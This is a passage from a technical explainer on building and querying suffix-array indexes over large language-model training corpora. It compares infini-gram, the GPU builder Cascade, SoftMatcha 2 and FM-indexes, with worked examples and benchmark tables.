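Programmers copy whole libraries and licence texts into their projects, and code contains a lot of repeated layout. The most frequent string of eight tokens in the GitHub files is a row of tabs, which occurs 46 million times. Khan and Pandey found that about 77% of the positions in those files share their next 16 tokens with some other position, compared with 12% in C4 and 7% in the Dolma sample. The length of the longest repeat affects indexing speed much less. It is about 520,000 tokens in both the GitHub files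 and the arXiv papers, but infini-gram indexed the papers four times as fast per token because only 18% of their positions share their next 16 tokens with another.

SA-IS on its own doesn't have this problem, because it takes about the same number of steps however repetitive the text is. libsais sorted the GitHub files in 79 minutes, while infini-gram took 113. Infini-gram was faster on the four other corpora that fitted in memory.

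### The comparison limit

Infini-gram's merge stops comparing two suffixes after 100,000 bytes, or 50,000 tokens, to limit the time spent on long repeats. All seven corpora contain repeats longer than this. The longest, in the Pile, is 2.2 million tokens, even though the Pile's makers had removed duplicate documents. Two suffixes that share their first 50,000 tokens can therefore be in the wrong order, so the result is not quite a true suffix array.

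For example, if the merge compares at most two letters when indexing "banana", it treats the suffixes "ana$" and "anana$" as equal because both begin with "an". It may then put "anana$" in row 2 and "ana$" in row 3, the reverse of the correct order. A search for "an" still finds its first match in row 2 and its last in row 3, so it returns the correct count of 2.

A search for "anan", which is longer than the limit, returns a count of 0 even though the string is in the text. The computer starts at row 3 and finds "ana$", which sorts before "anan", so it discards row 3 and everything above it, including the real match in row 2.

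The same reasoning covers any query of up to 50,000 tokens. Two suffixes in the wrong order share their first 50,000 tokens, so either both begin with the query or neither does. Swapping them therefore can't move a match out of the run of matching rows or bring a non-match in. The binary search compares no more tokens than the query contains, so it gets the same result from either suffix. The count and the list of positions are correct, provided that the blocks also overlapped by at least 50,000 tokens when the software sorted them.

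Khan and Pandey's tests are consistent with this. They ran the same 18 batches of queries, with queries of up to 1,000 tokens, through both systems on each of the seven corpora. Cascade compares suffixes in full, and the counts matched in every batch. English web text averages 3.8 bytes per token, so a query would need about 190,000 characters, the length of a short novel, before the limit could affect its count. Repeats of 50 tokens are also unaffected, because suffixes that share their first 50 tokens still end up in one unbroken block.

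## How can graphics processors build it faster?

A graphics processor (GPU) runs many thousands of threads at once and reads scattered places in its own memory quickly, so it suits the sorting that takes up most of a build. The GPU in Khan and Pandey's server can do 6.5 to 15 billion random reads a second, three to seven times as many as the server's 128 ordinary processor cores combined. But the GPU has only 96 gigabytes of memory, about a tenth of the server's main memory, and earlier GPU programs had to fit all their working data there. Cascade, which Khan and Pandey published in October 2026, avoids this limit and built indexes of up to 238 billion tokens with one GPU.

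SA-IS is hard to run on a GPU because each placement depends on earlier ones. In *Engineering Lightweight Burrows-Wheeler Transform Construction on the GPU via Prefix-Free Parsing*, Kurpicz and Paris (2026) say they know of no GPU program that uses SA-IS. Most GPU programs use prefix doubling, the method Manber and Myers used to build the first suffix arrays.

### Prefix doubling

Prefix doubling sorts the suffixes in rounds. In the first round, the computer compares only their opening letters and gives each suffix a rank, which is the number of suffixes that sort before it so far. Suffixes with the same opening share a rank. Each later round doubles the length compared without reading the text again.

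In "banana$", the first round gives $ rank 0, the three suffixes that begin with a rank 1, "banana$" rank 4 and the two that begin with n rank 5. To sort by the first two letters, the computer pairs each suffix's rank with the rank of the suffix that starts one position later. The suffix after "anana$" is "nana$", so the pair for "anana$" is (1, 5). "ana$" has the same pair, but "a$" has (1, 0), so it sorts before both.

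Each rank now covers two letters. Pairing it with the rank of the suffix two positions later compares four letters, which separates the remaining ties:

| Position | Suffix | Rank by one letter | Pair | Rank by two letters | Pair | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $ | 0 | | 0 | | 0 |
| 5 | a$ | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | | 1 |
| 3 | ana$ | 1 | (1, 5) | 2 | (2, 1) | 2 |
| 1 | anana$ | 1 | (1, 5) | 2 | (2, 2) | 3 |
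| 0 | banana$ | 4 | | 4 | | 4 |
| 4 | na$ | 5 | (5, 1) | 5 | (5, 0) | 5 |
| 2 | nana$ | 5 | (5, 1) | 5 | (5, 5) | 6 |

Once a suffix has a rank that no other suffix shares, its position is final and later rounds can skip it. *Fast Parallel Suffix Array on the GPU* (Wang, Baxter and Owens, 2015) describes a program that does this and combines prefix doubling with another method. On large texts, the program was 2.3 to 4.4 times faster than an earlier GPU program that used prefix doubling alone.

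Prefix doubling works well on long repeats, which slow down infini-gram's merge. In the earlier example of a 10,000-token file that occurs twice, the merge needs about 50 million token comparisons. If the first round compares 16 tokens, as it does in Cascade, prefix doubling needs at most 10 more rounds. The two copies have 20,000 suffixes, so those rounds involve at most 200,000 pairs of ranks. Even the Pile's longest repeat, of 2.2 million tokens, takes at most 18 more rounds.

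### The table of ranks

To form a pair, the computer needs the rank of a second suffix, whose distance from the first doubles every round. Programs usually keep every suffix's current rank in a table. They read scattered entries and rewrite the table in each round, so it has to stay in memory.

On a GPU, the table and other working data soon fill the memory. In Kurpicz and Paris's tests, Ilya Grebnov's GPU library libcubwt needed 20.4 bytes of GPU memory per character. It processed ordinary text at about 700 million characters a second, but on a 24-gigabyte card it could handle only the first 1.2 billion characters of an English text. It accepts only one-byte symbols, while tokens take two bytes each. Khan and Pandey estimate that GPU programs of this kind would reach about 1.6 billion tokens on their 96-gigabyte card, a fifth of the smallest corpus they tested. The GPU tool for finding repeated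 text described in RAPIDS's *Deduplication* accepts at most 2 gigabytes at a time.

Several GPUs can pool their memory. *Accelerating bioinformatics applications on CUDA-enabled multi-GPU systems* describes a server with eight GPUs that built the suffix array of a human genome in 3.44 seconds. But C4 is much larger, with 198 billion tokens compared with the genome's roughly 3 billion letters.

Another option is to divide the suffixes into partitions and sort one partition at a time on the GPU. The rank table must still cover the whole corpus, so it moves to main memory. It takes five bytes per token, plus two for the token itself. Khan and Pandey estimate that their server, which has a terabyte of main memory, would run out at about 130 billion tokens.

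### How Cascade does without the table

Cascade first divides the suffixes into partitions that each fill one continuous part of the finished array. To set the boundaries, it picks random positions in the corpus, sorts the 8-token strings that start there, and chooses some of them as "splitters". Each partition receives all the suffixes whose first eight tokens fall between two splitters. If "banana$" had one partition for each first letter, the "a" partition would hold three suffixes and fill rows 1 to 3, because only "$", in row 0, comes before them. Cascade can therefore sort each partition separately and write it to its place in the array without a merge.

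The splitters have to produce partitions small enough for the GPU. For C4, Cascade samples roughly 4,800 positions per partition and creates 767 partitions of about 260 million suffixes each. Across the seven test corpora, the largest partition was at most 5.3% over its target size. But suffixes with the same first eight tokens always go into the same partition, so a very common string could overfill one. The most common 8-token string in the Pile, a run of 128 spaces from plain-text tables, occurs 55 million times and would fill about a fifth of a partition. With 4-token splitters, the suffixes that start with the most common string in the GitHub code would not fit in one partition, and Cascade would stop before sorting.

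Cascade's main new idea is its way of passing ranks between partitions. Like *caps-sa 0.6.0*, a package that builds suffix arrays on ordinary processors and disks, it uses the existing technique of sampling to divide up the output. But caps-sa sorts by comparing the suffixes' text, which it keeps in memory.

In any round, each rank is used for at most one suffix. If the current distance is 16 tokens, the rank of the suffix at position 1,000 is used only for the suffix at position 984. Cascade therefore sends a 9-byte message, containing the position 984 and the rank, to the partition that holds that suffix, instead of storing the rank for later lookup. When the GPU next processes that partition, it matches the waiting messages to the suffixes and sorts the resulting pairs.

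### Why ranks within a partition are enough

Cascade counts ranks separately in each partition, so comparing ranks from different partitions can give the wrong order. With one partition per letter, "nana$", "na$" and "$" would all have rank 0 in their own partitions after the first round. The suffixes "anana$", "ana$" and "a$" would then all get the pair (0, 0), although "a$" should sort first.

Cascade solves this in the first round by sorting suffixes that share the same opening tokens according to which partition will supply their next rank. That is the $ partition for "a$" and the n partition for "ana$" and "anana$". Since $ comes before n, "a$" sorts first. The other two stay tied, but their next ranks will both come from the n partition, so those ranks can be compared.

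The same holds in every later round. Suppose suffixes A and B are still tied after Cascade has compared the ranks of two suffixes further along the text, A′ and B′. Those ranks were equal and came from one partition, so A′ and B′ are also tied. By the same rule, the next ranks for A′ and B′ will come from a single partition. A and B will use those same ranks next, because the distance has doubled. Khan and Pandey prove this by induction and call it target coherence.

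Partitioning also makes the ranks smaller. A rank within a partition takes 31 bits, so a pair fits into one 64-bit number, which a GPU can sort quickly. Ranks over the whole Pile would take 38 bits each, or 76 bits for a pair.

Cascade stops processing finished suffixes, but it may still need their ranks several rounds later, so it forwards those ranks to earlier positions. In the text "abcaxabcay$", the first round finishes the suffix that begins with x, at position 4. Its rank then goes to position 3, one place before x. In the next round, Cascade forwards the rank from position 3 to position 2, two places before x, and in the round after that from position 2 to position 0, four places before x. Each of these suffixes is finished as soon as it receives the rank, since no other suffix can receive the same one.

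### Using main memory and disk

Without the rank table, Cascade needs random access to only two large structures: the text and a map from each suffix to its partition. It keeps both in main memory if they fit. It reads and writes everything else sequentially, which is fast on disks. The GPU holds at most three partitions at a time, and the rest of the data stays in main memory.

When main memory is full, Cascade moves data to solid-state disk, starting with the records of finished suffixes, which it won't need until it writes the final array. If the text and the map don't fit in memory together, Cascade keeps the map on disk until it has finished with the text. For the Pile, the first round alone wrote 3.4 terabytes of temporary data to the server's two drives.

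### The tests

Khan and Pandey compared Cascade with infini-gram's build software and with libsais on the same server and the same seven corpora, of 8 to 238 billion tokens. They let infini-gram use all 128 cores and the same share of memory as Cascade, and had it index each corpus as a single shard. The comparison with infini-gram covers the whole build, but the comparison with libsais covers only the sorting, which favours libsais. Each reported time is the median of three runs.

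| Corpus | Tokens (billions) | Cascade's build time (minutes) | Times faster than infini-gram | Times faster than libsais | Later rounds per suffix, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma sample | 8 | 1 | 3.0 | 10.5 | 0.15 |
| Stack Exchange | 22 | 2 | 4.7 | 8.4 | 0.53 |
| Wikipedia | 24 | 2 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 0.25 |
| arXiv papers | 30 | 3 | 4.4 | 7.3 | 0.61 |
| GitHub code | 64 | 14 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 4.50 |
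| C4 | 198 | 23 | 4.6 | out of memory | 0.22 |
| The Pile | 238 | 37 | 3.6 | out of memory | 0.64 |

The last column shows why Cascade's lead varies. Most suffixes in ordinary text are finished after the first round, but those in the GitHub code go through 4.5 more rounds on average. These extra rounds took three fifths of Cascade's time on the code. Infini-gram's merge slowed even more, so Cascade's lead over it was largest on code. Its lead over libsais was smallest on code, because repetition doesn't add to the work of SA-IS.

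Disk speed limited Cascade on the Pile. The first round took 4.4 nanoseconds per token, compared with about 2.5 on the corpora whose temporary data fitted in memory. Faster drives would probably shorten that build.

libsais keeps an eight-byte position for each two-byte token, which limits it to about 100 billion tokens on this server. Grebnov, in *libsais*, the library's documentation, refers users who want faster builds to libcubwt, but libcubwt couldn't build any of the seven corpora.

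The GPU accounts for only part of Cascade's gains over infini-gram. Cascade also uses the server's 128 cores to look up text and move data, and it sorts by a different method. Khan and Pandey's comparison doesn't show how fast that sorting method would be without a GPU. The team that wrote Cascade ran all the timings on one server, but the code is public, so other people can repeat them.

Cascade's finished arrays are exact, unlike infini-gram's. Khan and Pandey checked each one with a separate program, which confirmed that it contained every position exactly once and that every pair of neighbouring suffixes was in the right order.

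Cascade would take an estimated a little under three hours to build the index for RedPajama, compared with about 13.5 hours for infini-gram by the same method. Saving about ten hours matters little for an index that people will search for years, but it matters more to a developer who has to rebuild after changing a filter or tokenizer, or who uses the array to remove duplicates before each training run.

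### Building with less memory

Khan and Pandey imitated smaller GPUs by dividing two corpora into more and smaller partitions. Cutting GPU memory use from about 79 gigabytes to 5 made the build take 1.3 times as long for the arXiv papers and 1.5 times as long for the GitHub code. At 5 gigabytes, the code needed 20-token splitters because the suffixes that begin with eight tabs no longer fitted into one partition. A real 5-gigabyte card would probably be slower still, since it would also have a weaker processor.

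Cascade can also run with less main memory. At minimum, it needs enough for the text, one bit per suffix to mark whether it is finished, and about 53 gigabytes of working space. With that minimum, the build for the arXiv papers used 117 gigabytes instead of the earlier 584 and took 1.7 times as long. The build for the code used 189 gigabytes instead of 963 and took 3.3 times as long. Even so, the code build would take about 46 minutes, less than half the 113 minutes infini-gram took with the full memory.

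Khan and Pandey estimate from this minimum that their server could index about 420 billion tokens at once, compared with 130 billion if it had to hold a rank table. Disk space might be a limit sooner, because Cascade's temporary data can reach 18 bytes per token, or 7.6 terabytes for 420 billion tokens, and the two drives hold 7.7 terabytes in total. Cascade would need less in practice, because it skips messages to suffixes already known to be finished and keeps some data in memory. The largest corpus it has indexed is the Pile.

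Cascade makes the build faster but does not reduce the number of shards, because Infini-gram can build shards of about the same size on such a server.

### Other ways to build large arrays

Kurpicz and Paris's program, also from October 2026, reduces the GPU memory needed for each character. It cuts the text into phrases wherever certain short strings occur, so it can sort the ending of a repeated phrase once instead of once per copy. On the 24-gigabyte card, it processed all 2.2 billion characters of the English text that libcubwt couldn't finish. But it was 2.0 to 3.2 times slower than libcubwt on five of six texts with little repetition. Its working data must still fit in the GPU's memory, and it accepts at most 4 gibibytes of text. It also produces a different result, the Burrows–Wheeler transform, which lists the character before each suffix in sorted order and is the basis of compressed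 indexes.

Khan and Pandey state that Cascade is, as far as they know, the first GPU builder for general text larger than GPU memory. An older NVIDIA library had also handled input larger than GPU memory, but only for DNA fragments in the example NVIDIA gives. According to NVIDIA's *sufsort page*, it has processed 500 million fragments of 100 letters each on a card with 5 gigabytes of memory. Even at two bits per letter, that is 12.5 gigabytes of input. The statement still seems fair as worded, because the library produced the Burrows–Wheeler transform and worked on short fragments. Two fragments can share at most 100 letters, so the library never has to sort through the very long repeats found in web text and code.

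A cluster of ordinary computers can hold a much larger text than one server. But *Fast and Lightweight Distributed Suffix Array Construction* (Haag, Kurpicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that even well-designed cluster programs need memory 30 to 60 times the size of the input, so a terabyte of text would take at least 30 terabytes. The paper's own program, an early version, also uses splitters and processes one group of suffixes at a time. It needs less than half the memory of the fastest existing program.

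### A single index over a trillion tokens

No one has published a single suffix array over a trillion tokens, although one exists for a trillion bytes. The University of Helsinki's *Parallel external memory suffix array construction* describes pSAscan, a disk-based program that built a suffix array for a one-tebibyte file (1.1 trillion bytes) on a machine with 120 gibibytes of memory. The build took a little over a week and used 7.2 tebibytes of disk. pSAscan accepts only one-byte symbols, so it can't sort two-byte tokens.

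Cascade needs at least two bytes and one bit of memory per token, plus working space, so it would need about 2.2 terabytes for a trillion tokens. It would also need up to 18 terabytes of disk for temporary data and 5 terabytes for the finished array. A single index of RedPajama would need positions wider than five bytes.

Khan and Pandey describe a variant that wouldn't keep the text in memory. It would copy the first 16 tokens of every suffix into that suffix's record, increasing the temporary data to about 37 bytes per token, or 37 terabytes for a trillion tokens. They decided against it because, on their corpora, the memory saved wouldn't have justified the extra disk traffic.

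They haven't built a version for several GPUs or several servers either, but name it as a next step. Partitions within a round are independent, so different GPUs could sort them at the same time. More GPUs in one server would speed up the sorting, but main memory would still limit corpus size. Several servers could divide the text between them, but would have to send many of the rank messages over a network.

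## What determines how long a query takes?

When the index is on disk, a count query spends most of its time waiting for the disk. Each of the roughly 40 steps of a binary search needs two random reads, which fetch small blocks from unpredictable places. The first read gets an entry of the suffix array, and the second gets the text that entry points to. The second read can't start until the first has finished, and the software can't choose the next entry until it has compared the text with the query. The search therefore has to do about 80 reads one after another.

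### One query, read by read

OLMoTrace has to search 12 shards for every query, which Liu and colleagues calculate takes 40 × 2 × 12 = 960 disk reads. Its disks, on Google's cloud, can handle up to 80,000 random reads a second. At that rate, 960 reads take 12 milliseconds.

At that rate the disks can serve about 83 queries a second, however many processors the machine has. The time for a single query on an idle system depends instead on how quickly the disk completes each read. The software searches the 12 shards at the same time, so the query takes as long as 80 reads in a row. During that time the disks have spare capacity for other queries.

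Sharding accounts for most of the 960 reads. A single array over the same 4.6 trillion tokens would need 42 steps, or 84 reads.

The number of reads is lower than 960, because the operating system keeps recently read parts of the files in spare memory, in pages of 4 kilobytes. Every search of a shard starts at the same middle row, and its first 20 steps can reach only about a million rows. The pages for those rows and for the text they point to fit in 9 gigabytes. The last ten or so steps also need fewer reads, because one page holds 819 five-byte entries and usually contains all the remaining rows. Khan and Pandey counted the pages that infini-gram read from disk in large batches of queries on C4, with the text already in memory. The median was six pages of the suffix array per query, although finding each edge of a block takes 33 to 38 steps on their corpora.

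OLMoTrace's speed also suggests that 960 is too high. The system makes one such search for each token of a model's response, and the responses in its speed test averaged 458 tokens. At 12 milliseconds each, the searches would take 5.5 seconds per response, but OLMoTrace averaged 4.46 seconds, including the time to fetch documents.

Counting a string's occurrences requires finding both ends of the block of matching rows. Infini-gram originally ran the two searches at the same time, which roughly halved the wait, and OLMoTrace's version combines them into one. The two searches follow the same path until they reach a matching row. For a string that occurs ten times, they differ in about the last three steps. For "University of Washington", which occurs 2.3 million times in RedPajama, they would differ in about the last 21 steps if the index were a single array.

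Searching from disk still takes some memory, because the operating system needs a table that records where each page of the index is. The table is 0.2% of the size of the index files. OLMoTrace's index is 38.5 terabytes, so its table takes about 77 gigabytes, and each machine was therefore given 256 gigabytes of memory.

### Query length and query type

A long query takes hardly any longer than a short one. The system fetches a whole page of 2,048 tokens even when the software needs only one, so comparing 1,000 tokens takes one read, or two if the passage crosses a page boundary. Most comparisons stop after a few tokens because the text differs from the query.

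Liu and colleagues timed infini-gram on one machine with 8 processor cores and the index stored on a solid-state drive. The table gives the average time per query, in milliseconds, for queries drawn from the Pile's validation text.

| Type of query | The Pile (360 billion tokens, 2 shards) | RedPajama (1.4 trillion tokens, 8 shards) |
|---|---|---|
| Count 1 token | 7 | 9 |
| Count 2 tokens | 13 | 20 |
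| Count 10 tokens | 13 | 18 |
| Count 1,000 tokens | 14 | 19 |
| Probability of one next token, from the 4 tokens before it | 19 | 30 |
| Probability of every possible next token, from the 4 tokens before it | 31 | 39 |
| Probability of one next token, from the longest match | 90 | 135 |
| The same, for consecutive tokens of a document | 12 | 20 |
| Probability of every possible next token, from the longest match | 88 | 180 |

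Single-token queries are probably faster because the vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens, so the pages they need are soon in memory. In Khan and Pandey's batches on C4, infini-gram read 0.28 pages from disk per single-token query and about 8 per 10-token query.

RedPajama has about four times as many tokens and shards as the Pile, but counts took only about 1.4 times as long because the software searches the shards in parallel, one per core in this test. Searching them one after another would take time proportional to the number of shards. Yoneda and colleagues timed infini-gram over a much wider range of sizes. On 8.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, 95% of queries finished within 8.3 milliseconds. On the full 1.4 trillion tokens, about 160 times as many, 95% finished within 11 milliseconds, which is only about a third longer.

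To compute the probability of a next token, infini-gram counts the preceding string first without that token and then with it. Every row that matches the longer string is also in the block of rows that match the shorter one, so the second search covers only that block. This can at most halve the query time.

The longest-match queries take several counts because the software has to find how much of the preceding text occurs in the corpus. It counts longer and longer endings of that text until one has a count of zero, then finds the exact length by binary search. In the median case in Liu and colleagues' tests on the Pile, the last 6 tokens occurred in the corpus and the last 7 didn't. If the length doubles each time, the software counts the last 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens, then the last 6 and 7. Those six counts would take about 72 milliseconds at the speeds in the table, and the search for the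 next token adds a few more. The measured average was 90 milliseconds.

When the software processes a document token by token, it can skip most of these counts. The longest match for one token is at most one token longer than the match for the token before it, so the previous match narrows the search. Skipping the unnecessary counts cut the average query time on RedPajama from 135 milliseconds to 20.

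### Listing documents and combining terms

Counting a phrase requires finding only the two edges of its block in the suffix array, but the time to retrieve documents grows with the number retrieved. The pointers in a block are next to each other on disk, but the passages they point to are scattered. Fetching one page of text for each of the 2.3 million occurrences of "University of Washington" would take 29 seconds on OLMoTrace's disks. OLMoTrace's developers added a way to fetch several documents in parallel, which shortens the wait when a user needs only a few.

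Infini-gram also accepts queries that join terms with AND and OR. An OR query needs little more than a separate count for each term. An AND query takes much more work, because the software has to list every occurrence of each term and find the ones that are close together, by default within 100 tokens. The manual for infini-gram's Python package gives examples from the Pile's validation set. An OR query for "natural language processing" or "artificial intelligence" has 499 matches there. An AND query for "natural language processing" and "deep learning" has 6 matches at the default distance and 14 within 1,000 tokens.

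Inverted indexes have this same problem with common words, and infini-gram deals with it by sampling. If a term occurs more than 50,000 times, the software uses only a sample of its occurrences and marks the result as approximate. For "this" and "that" in the validation set, the default setting gave 982,128 matches, more than twice the exact count of 480,107. Raising the limit to 500,000 gave 430,527, which is 10% too low.

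The limit can't exceed 500,000 on the public query service. According to infini-gram's guide, sampling can produce a count of zero even for simple pairs such as "birds AND oil". An auditor therefore can't treat a zero from an approximate AND query as evidence that the terms never appear together. Counts of a single string are always exact.

If the preceding string occurs more than 1,000 times, the software also samples when it estimates the probability of every possible next token. Users can change this limit too. In the manual's small example, "processing" follows "natural language" in 76 of 257 cases, a probability of 0.30. With the limit set to 10, infini-gram estimated 0.37.

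### Reading ahead

Prefetching shortens the chain of reads by requesting data before the software knows whether it will need it. The row read after each comparison is the middle of either the upper or the lower half, and the row after that is one of four. To prepare for both steps, the software can request all six rows at once, although it will use only two of them. Liu and colleagues found that prefetching made infini-gram's queries about five times faster on average.

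The unused reads don't matter while the disk has spare capacity, but on a busy server they take capacity away from other queries. OLMoTrace runs hundreds of searches at once for a model response of several hundred tokens, which is enough to keep its disks fully occupied, so its developers turned prefetching off. Khan and Pandey found that prefetching also slowed infini-gram on large batches of queries. This happened on all seven of their corpora, even though their two drives together can serve about 22 times as many random reads a second as OLMoTrace's disks.

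### SoftMatcha 2: one disk read per lookup

SoftMatcha 2 gets most of its speed by doing the early steps of the search in memory, much as a reader uses the guide words at the top of a dictionary's pages to find the right page before reading any entries. Yoneda and colleagues built the index mainly for inexact search, which may need many exact lookups per query, but it also works for exact queries alone.

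To avoid a separate read of the text for each comparison, SoftMatcha 2 stores the first 12 tokens of every suffix, in sorted order. Its vocabulary has about 400,000 words, so each token takes 19 bits and each 12-token entry takes 29 bytes. It also keeps a copy of one of every 128 to 256 entries in memory. A binary search of this sample finds the two sampled entries that the query falls between, and the software then reads the entries between them from disk. If every 128th entry is sampled, each group of 128 entries takes 3,712 bytes and fits on one page.

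Yoneda and colleagues timed exact lookups on the full FineWeb-Edu corpus, using 400 queries of up to 10 tokens that Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro had written. They ran SoftMatcha 2 and infini-gram on the same rented Amazon server, which had 128 virtual processors, a terabyte of memory and 30 terabytes of fast local solid-state disk. SoftMatcha 2 finished 95% of the queries within 0.34 milliseconds, while infini-gram needed 11.05 milliseconds to finish the same share, about 33 times as long.

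Some of that advantage comes from earlier queries leaving useful pages in memory. The team cleared the memory before each run but not between queries. On a sample of 8.6 billion tokens, clearing it after every query raised SoftMatcha 2's time from 0.35 to 0.87 milliseconds and infini-gram's from 8.31 to 8.65. SoftMatcha 2 was then about 10 times faster instead of 24.

The design uses more disk space than Infini-gram's, whose index of FineWeb-Edu takes 9.9 terabytes. At 29 bytes per token, the sorted entries for the same corpus would take 40 terabytes, and the whole index would take 56. Many entries are identical because web pages repeat one another, so compressing the repeats reduces the sorted entries to 5.6 terabytes and the whole index to 21.6. The saving would probably be smaller on a corpus with less repetition.

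Only the 5.6 terabytes of sorted entries need a fast disk. The software uses the other 16 terabytes to show example passages, which takes 10 to 20 random reads per query. Yoneda and colleagues estimate that moving those 16 terabytes to ordinary hard disks would add 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to each query.

Building the index took 53.8 hours, compared with 61.2 hours for infini-gram on the same server. Both times seem to include tokenizing the text, so they aren't comparable with Khan and Pandey's build times.

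The other drawback is that a query can't be longer than 12 tokens. Yoneda and colleagues justify this limit with studies of how people search, including one in which 99.9% of web searches had 12 words or fewer. But an auditor may need to search for a sentence copied from a newspaper, which is often longer. The auditor could split the sentence into overlapping pieces, but finding every piece somewhere in the corpus wouldn't prove that the whole sentence occurs there. Storing longer entries would solve this problem but take much more space. For 50 tokens, the length Lee and colleagues used to find duplicates, each entry would take 119 bytes, and the entries for FineWeb-Edu would take about 164 terabytes before compression.

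### Cascade: searching in batches

Cascade's query engine keeps the ordinary suffix array and adds a similar sample. It stores the first 8 or 16 tokens of every 32nd suffix, or of every 128th for the largest corpora, in GPU memory. The GPU uses this sample to narrow each search to a short stretch of the suffix array. When every 32nd suffix is sampled, that stretch is 160 bytes long, and finding an edge of the range of matches within it takes 5 steps instead of the usual 33 to 38.

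Those last steps still compare the query with the text, so Cascade keeps the whole text in main memory, or in the graphics processor's memory if the index is small enough. For the Pile, the sample takes only 60 gigabytes, while the index itself takes 1.7 terabytes. Unlike SoftMatcha 2, Cascade has no 12-token limit. When a query is longer than the sampled strings, the table may leave a longer stretch to search, but the comparison with the text still covers the whole query.

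The engine is designed for large batches. While the GPU looks up one group of queries in the table, the CPU cores finish the searches for the previous group. Each core switches between 32 searches, working on one while it waits for data for another. If the suffix array is on disk, the engine also requests the pages for the next group in advance. This wastes fewer reads than infini-gram's prefetching because the table lookup has already identified the pages the search will need.

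Khan and Pandey compared the engine with infini-gram on 18 kinds of batches, most of them with 100,000 or a million queries. Some contained strings taken from the corpus, and others contained altered or random strings that mostly didn't occur in it. The results depended on where the index was:

| Corpus | Location of the suffix array | Median speedup over infini-gram |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma sample | graphics processor's memory | 32.6 |
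| Stack Exchange, Wikipedia, arXiv, GitHub | main memory | 15.7 to 18.3 |
| C4 and the Pile, none of the array in memory at the start | disk | 10.8 and 11.1 |
| C4 and the Pile, pages from earlier runs still in memory | disk | 15.2 and 14.8 |

Very long queries gained much less when the index was already in memory. For strings of 1,000 tokens, Cascade was only 2.0 to 2.6 times faster. A batch of 100,000 such strings contains 200 megabytes of query text, which the computer has to copy to the graphics processor before searching.

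Having the needed pages in memory increased speed more than changing the engine did. On C4, infini-gram's median speed was about 78,000 queries a second when it had to read the suffix array from disk. When the pages were already in memory, it ran the same queries 85 times as fast, at 6.6 million a second. Cascade's speed rose from about 780,000 to 111 million queries a second.

For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the text alone takes 2.8 terabytes, so Cascade's engine would need a server with more memory or several servers that each hold part of the text. SoftMatcha 2 avoids this problem because its sorted entries contain the tokens it needs for the comparison.

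### Comparing the published speeds

SoftMatcha 2's 33-fold speedup and Cascade's best figure of 32.6 measure different things. Yoneda and colleagues ran queries one after another and timed each one. Khan and Pandey measured how many queries a server could answer per second when it received them in bulk, and didn't report how long a single query takes with Cascade.

Khan and Pandey measured Infini-gram at 78,000 queries a second from disk, an average of 13 microseconds per query. Yoneda and colleagues measured 11 milliseconds, more than 800 times as long. Khan and Pandey's server ran many searches at once on 128 cores, so the individual searches weren't 800 times faster. The server also held the text in memory, the queries in each batch could reuse one another's pages, and the corpus was a seventh of the size.

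The 20 milliseconds in the original infini-gram tests is an average rather than a 95th percentile, and it comes from an 8-core machine with prefetching. Each newer team ran infini-gram and its own system on the same server, so the speedups within each paper are more informative than any comparison between papers. No one has yet published a test of SoftMatcha 2 and Cascade on the same machine.

Someone who types in one phrase at a time would hardly notice the difference between 20 milliseconds and 0.34 milliseconds. Speed matters more to someone with a million strings to check. At 12 milliseconds per string, the estimate for OLMoTrace's disks, checking them all would take more than three hours. At their median speeds for searching C4 from disk on Khan and Pandey's server, infini-gram would take 13 seconds and Cascade a little over one second.

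## How can the index be made smaller than the text?

An FM-index can be smaller than the text it covers because it replaces the text with a rearranged, compressed copy and omits most of the suffix array. The computer works out positions and passages from that copy on request. Paolo Ferragina and Giovanni Manzini introduced the structure in 2000, and geneticists often use it. Infini-gram mini uses an FM-index to search 83 terabytes of web text, and the index takes up 37 terabytes. Its searches are much slower than infini-gram's, especially for long strings.

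### The letter before each suffix

The rearranged copy is the Burrows–Wheeler transform, which lists the letter before each suffix in sorted order. For "banana$" it is the fourth column of this table:

| Row | Position | Suffix | Letter before it | Row of the suffix that starts with that letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | $ | a | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | a$ | n | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | ana$ | n | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | anana$ | b | 4 |
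| 4 | 0 | banana$ | $ | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | na$ | a | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | nana$ | a | 3 |

Read downwards, the transform is "annb$aa". (No letter comes before "banana$", so the end mark fills that row.)

The computer can step backwards through the text using the transform alone. The letter a appears in rows 0, 5 and 6, next to the suffixes "$", "na$" and "nana$". Putting an a in front of each gives "a$", "ana$" and "anana$", which are rows 1, 2 and 3, in the same order. So the first a in the transform belongs to the first row that begins with a, the second a to the second such row, and so on. This rule, called the last-to-first mapping, produces the last column of the table, so the index doesn't store that column.

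To apply the rule, the computer needs a short list of where each letter's rows begin (0 for $, 1 for a, 4 for b and 5 for n) and a count of how often the current row's letter occurs higher up in the transform. Row 5, for example, has an a. The rows for a begin at 1 and one a occurs higher up, so the next row is 1 + 1 = 2.

### Searching backwards

A search for "ana" starts with the last letter and adds the others in front:

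1. The suffixes that begin with "a" are in rows 1 to 3.
2. Within those rows, the transform has an n in rows 1 and 2. They are the first and second n, so they lead to rows 5 and 6, which begin with "na".
3. Rows 5 and 6 both have an a. These are the second and third a in the transform, so they lead to rows 2 and 3, which begin with "ana".

The count is 2, from the same two rows that binary search finds. A search for "nab" starts in row 4, the only row that begins with "b". The next step requires an "a" before that suffix, but the character there is "$", so the count is 0.

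Each step needs only two counts, however many rows the block has. In step 3, there is one a above row 5 and there are three from the top through row 6, so the new block runs from row 1 + 1 = 2 to row 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. The number of steps equals the length of the query, whereas in binary search it depends on the size of the corpus.

Adding letters in front is also a good way to find the longest ending of a passage that occurs in the corpus, a task for which infini-gram needs several counts. The computer keeps adding earlier letters until the count drops to zero.

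### Recovering positions and text

Rows 2 and 3 give the number of matches but not their positions. To find those, the index keeps a sample of the suffix array. Suppose it keeps every third row, which gives position 6 for row 0, position 1 for row 3 and position 2 for row 6. Row 3 is in the sample, so one match is at position 1. Row 2 is not, so the computer steps back one letter in the text, which leads to row 6. Row 6 is at position 2, so the other match is one letter later, at position 3.

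Xu and colleagues say that this takes at most as many steps as the gap between sampled entries. That limit would hold if the samples were spaced evenly through the text, but they describe samples spaced evenly through the sorted rows. In that case the gap is closer to an average than a maximum, so some matches will take more steps.

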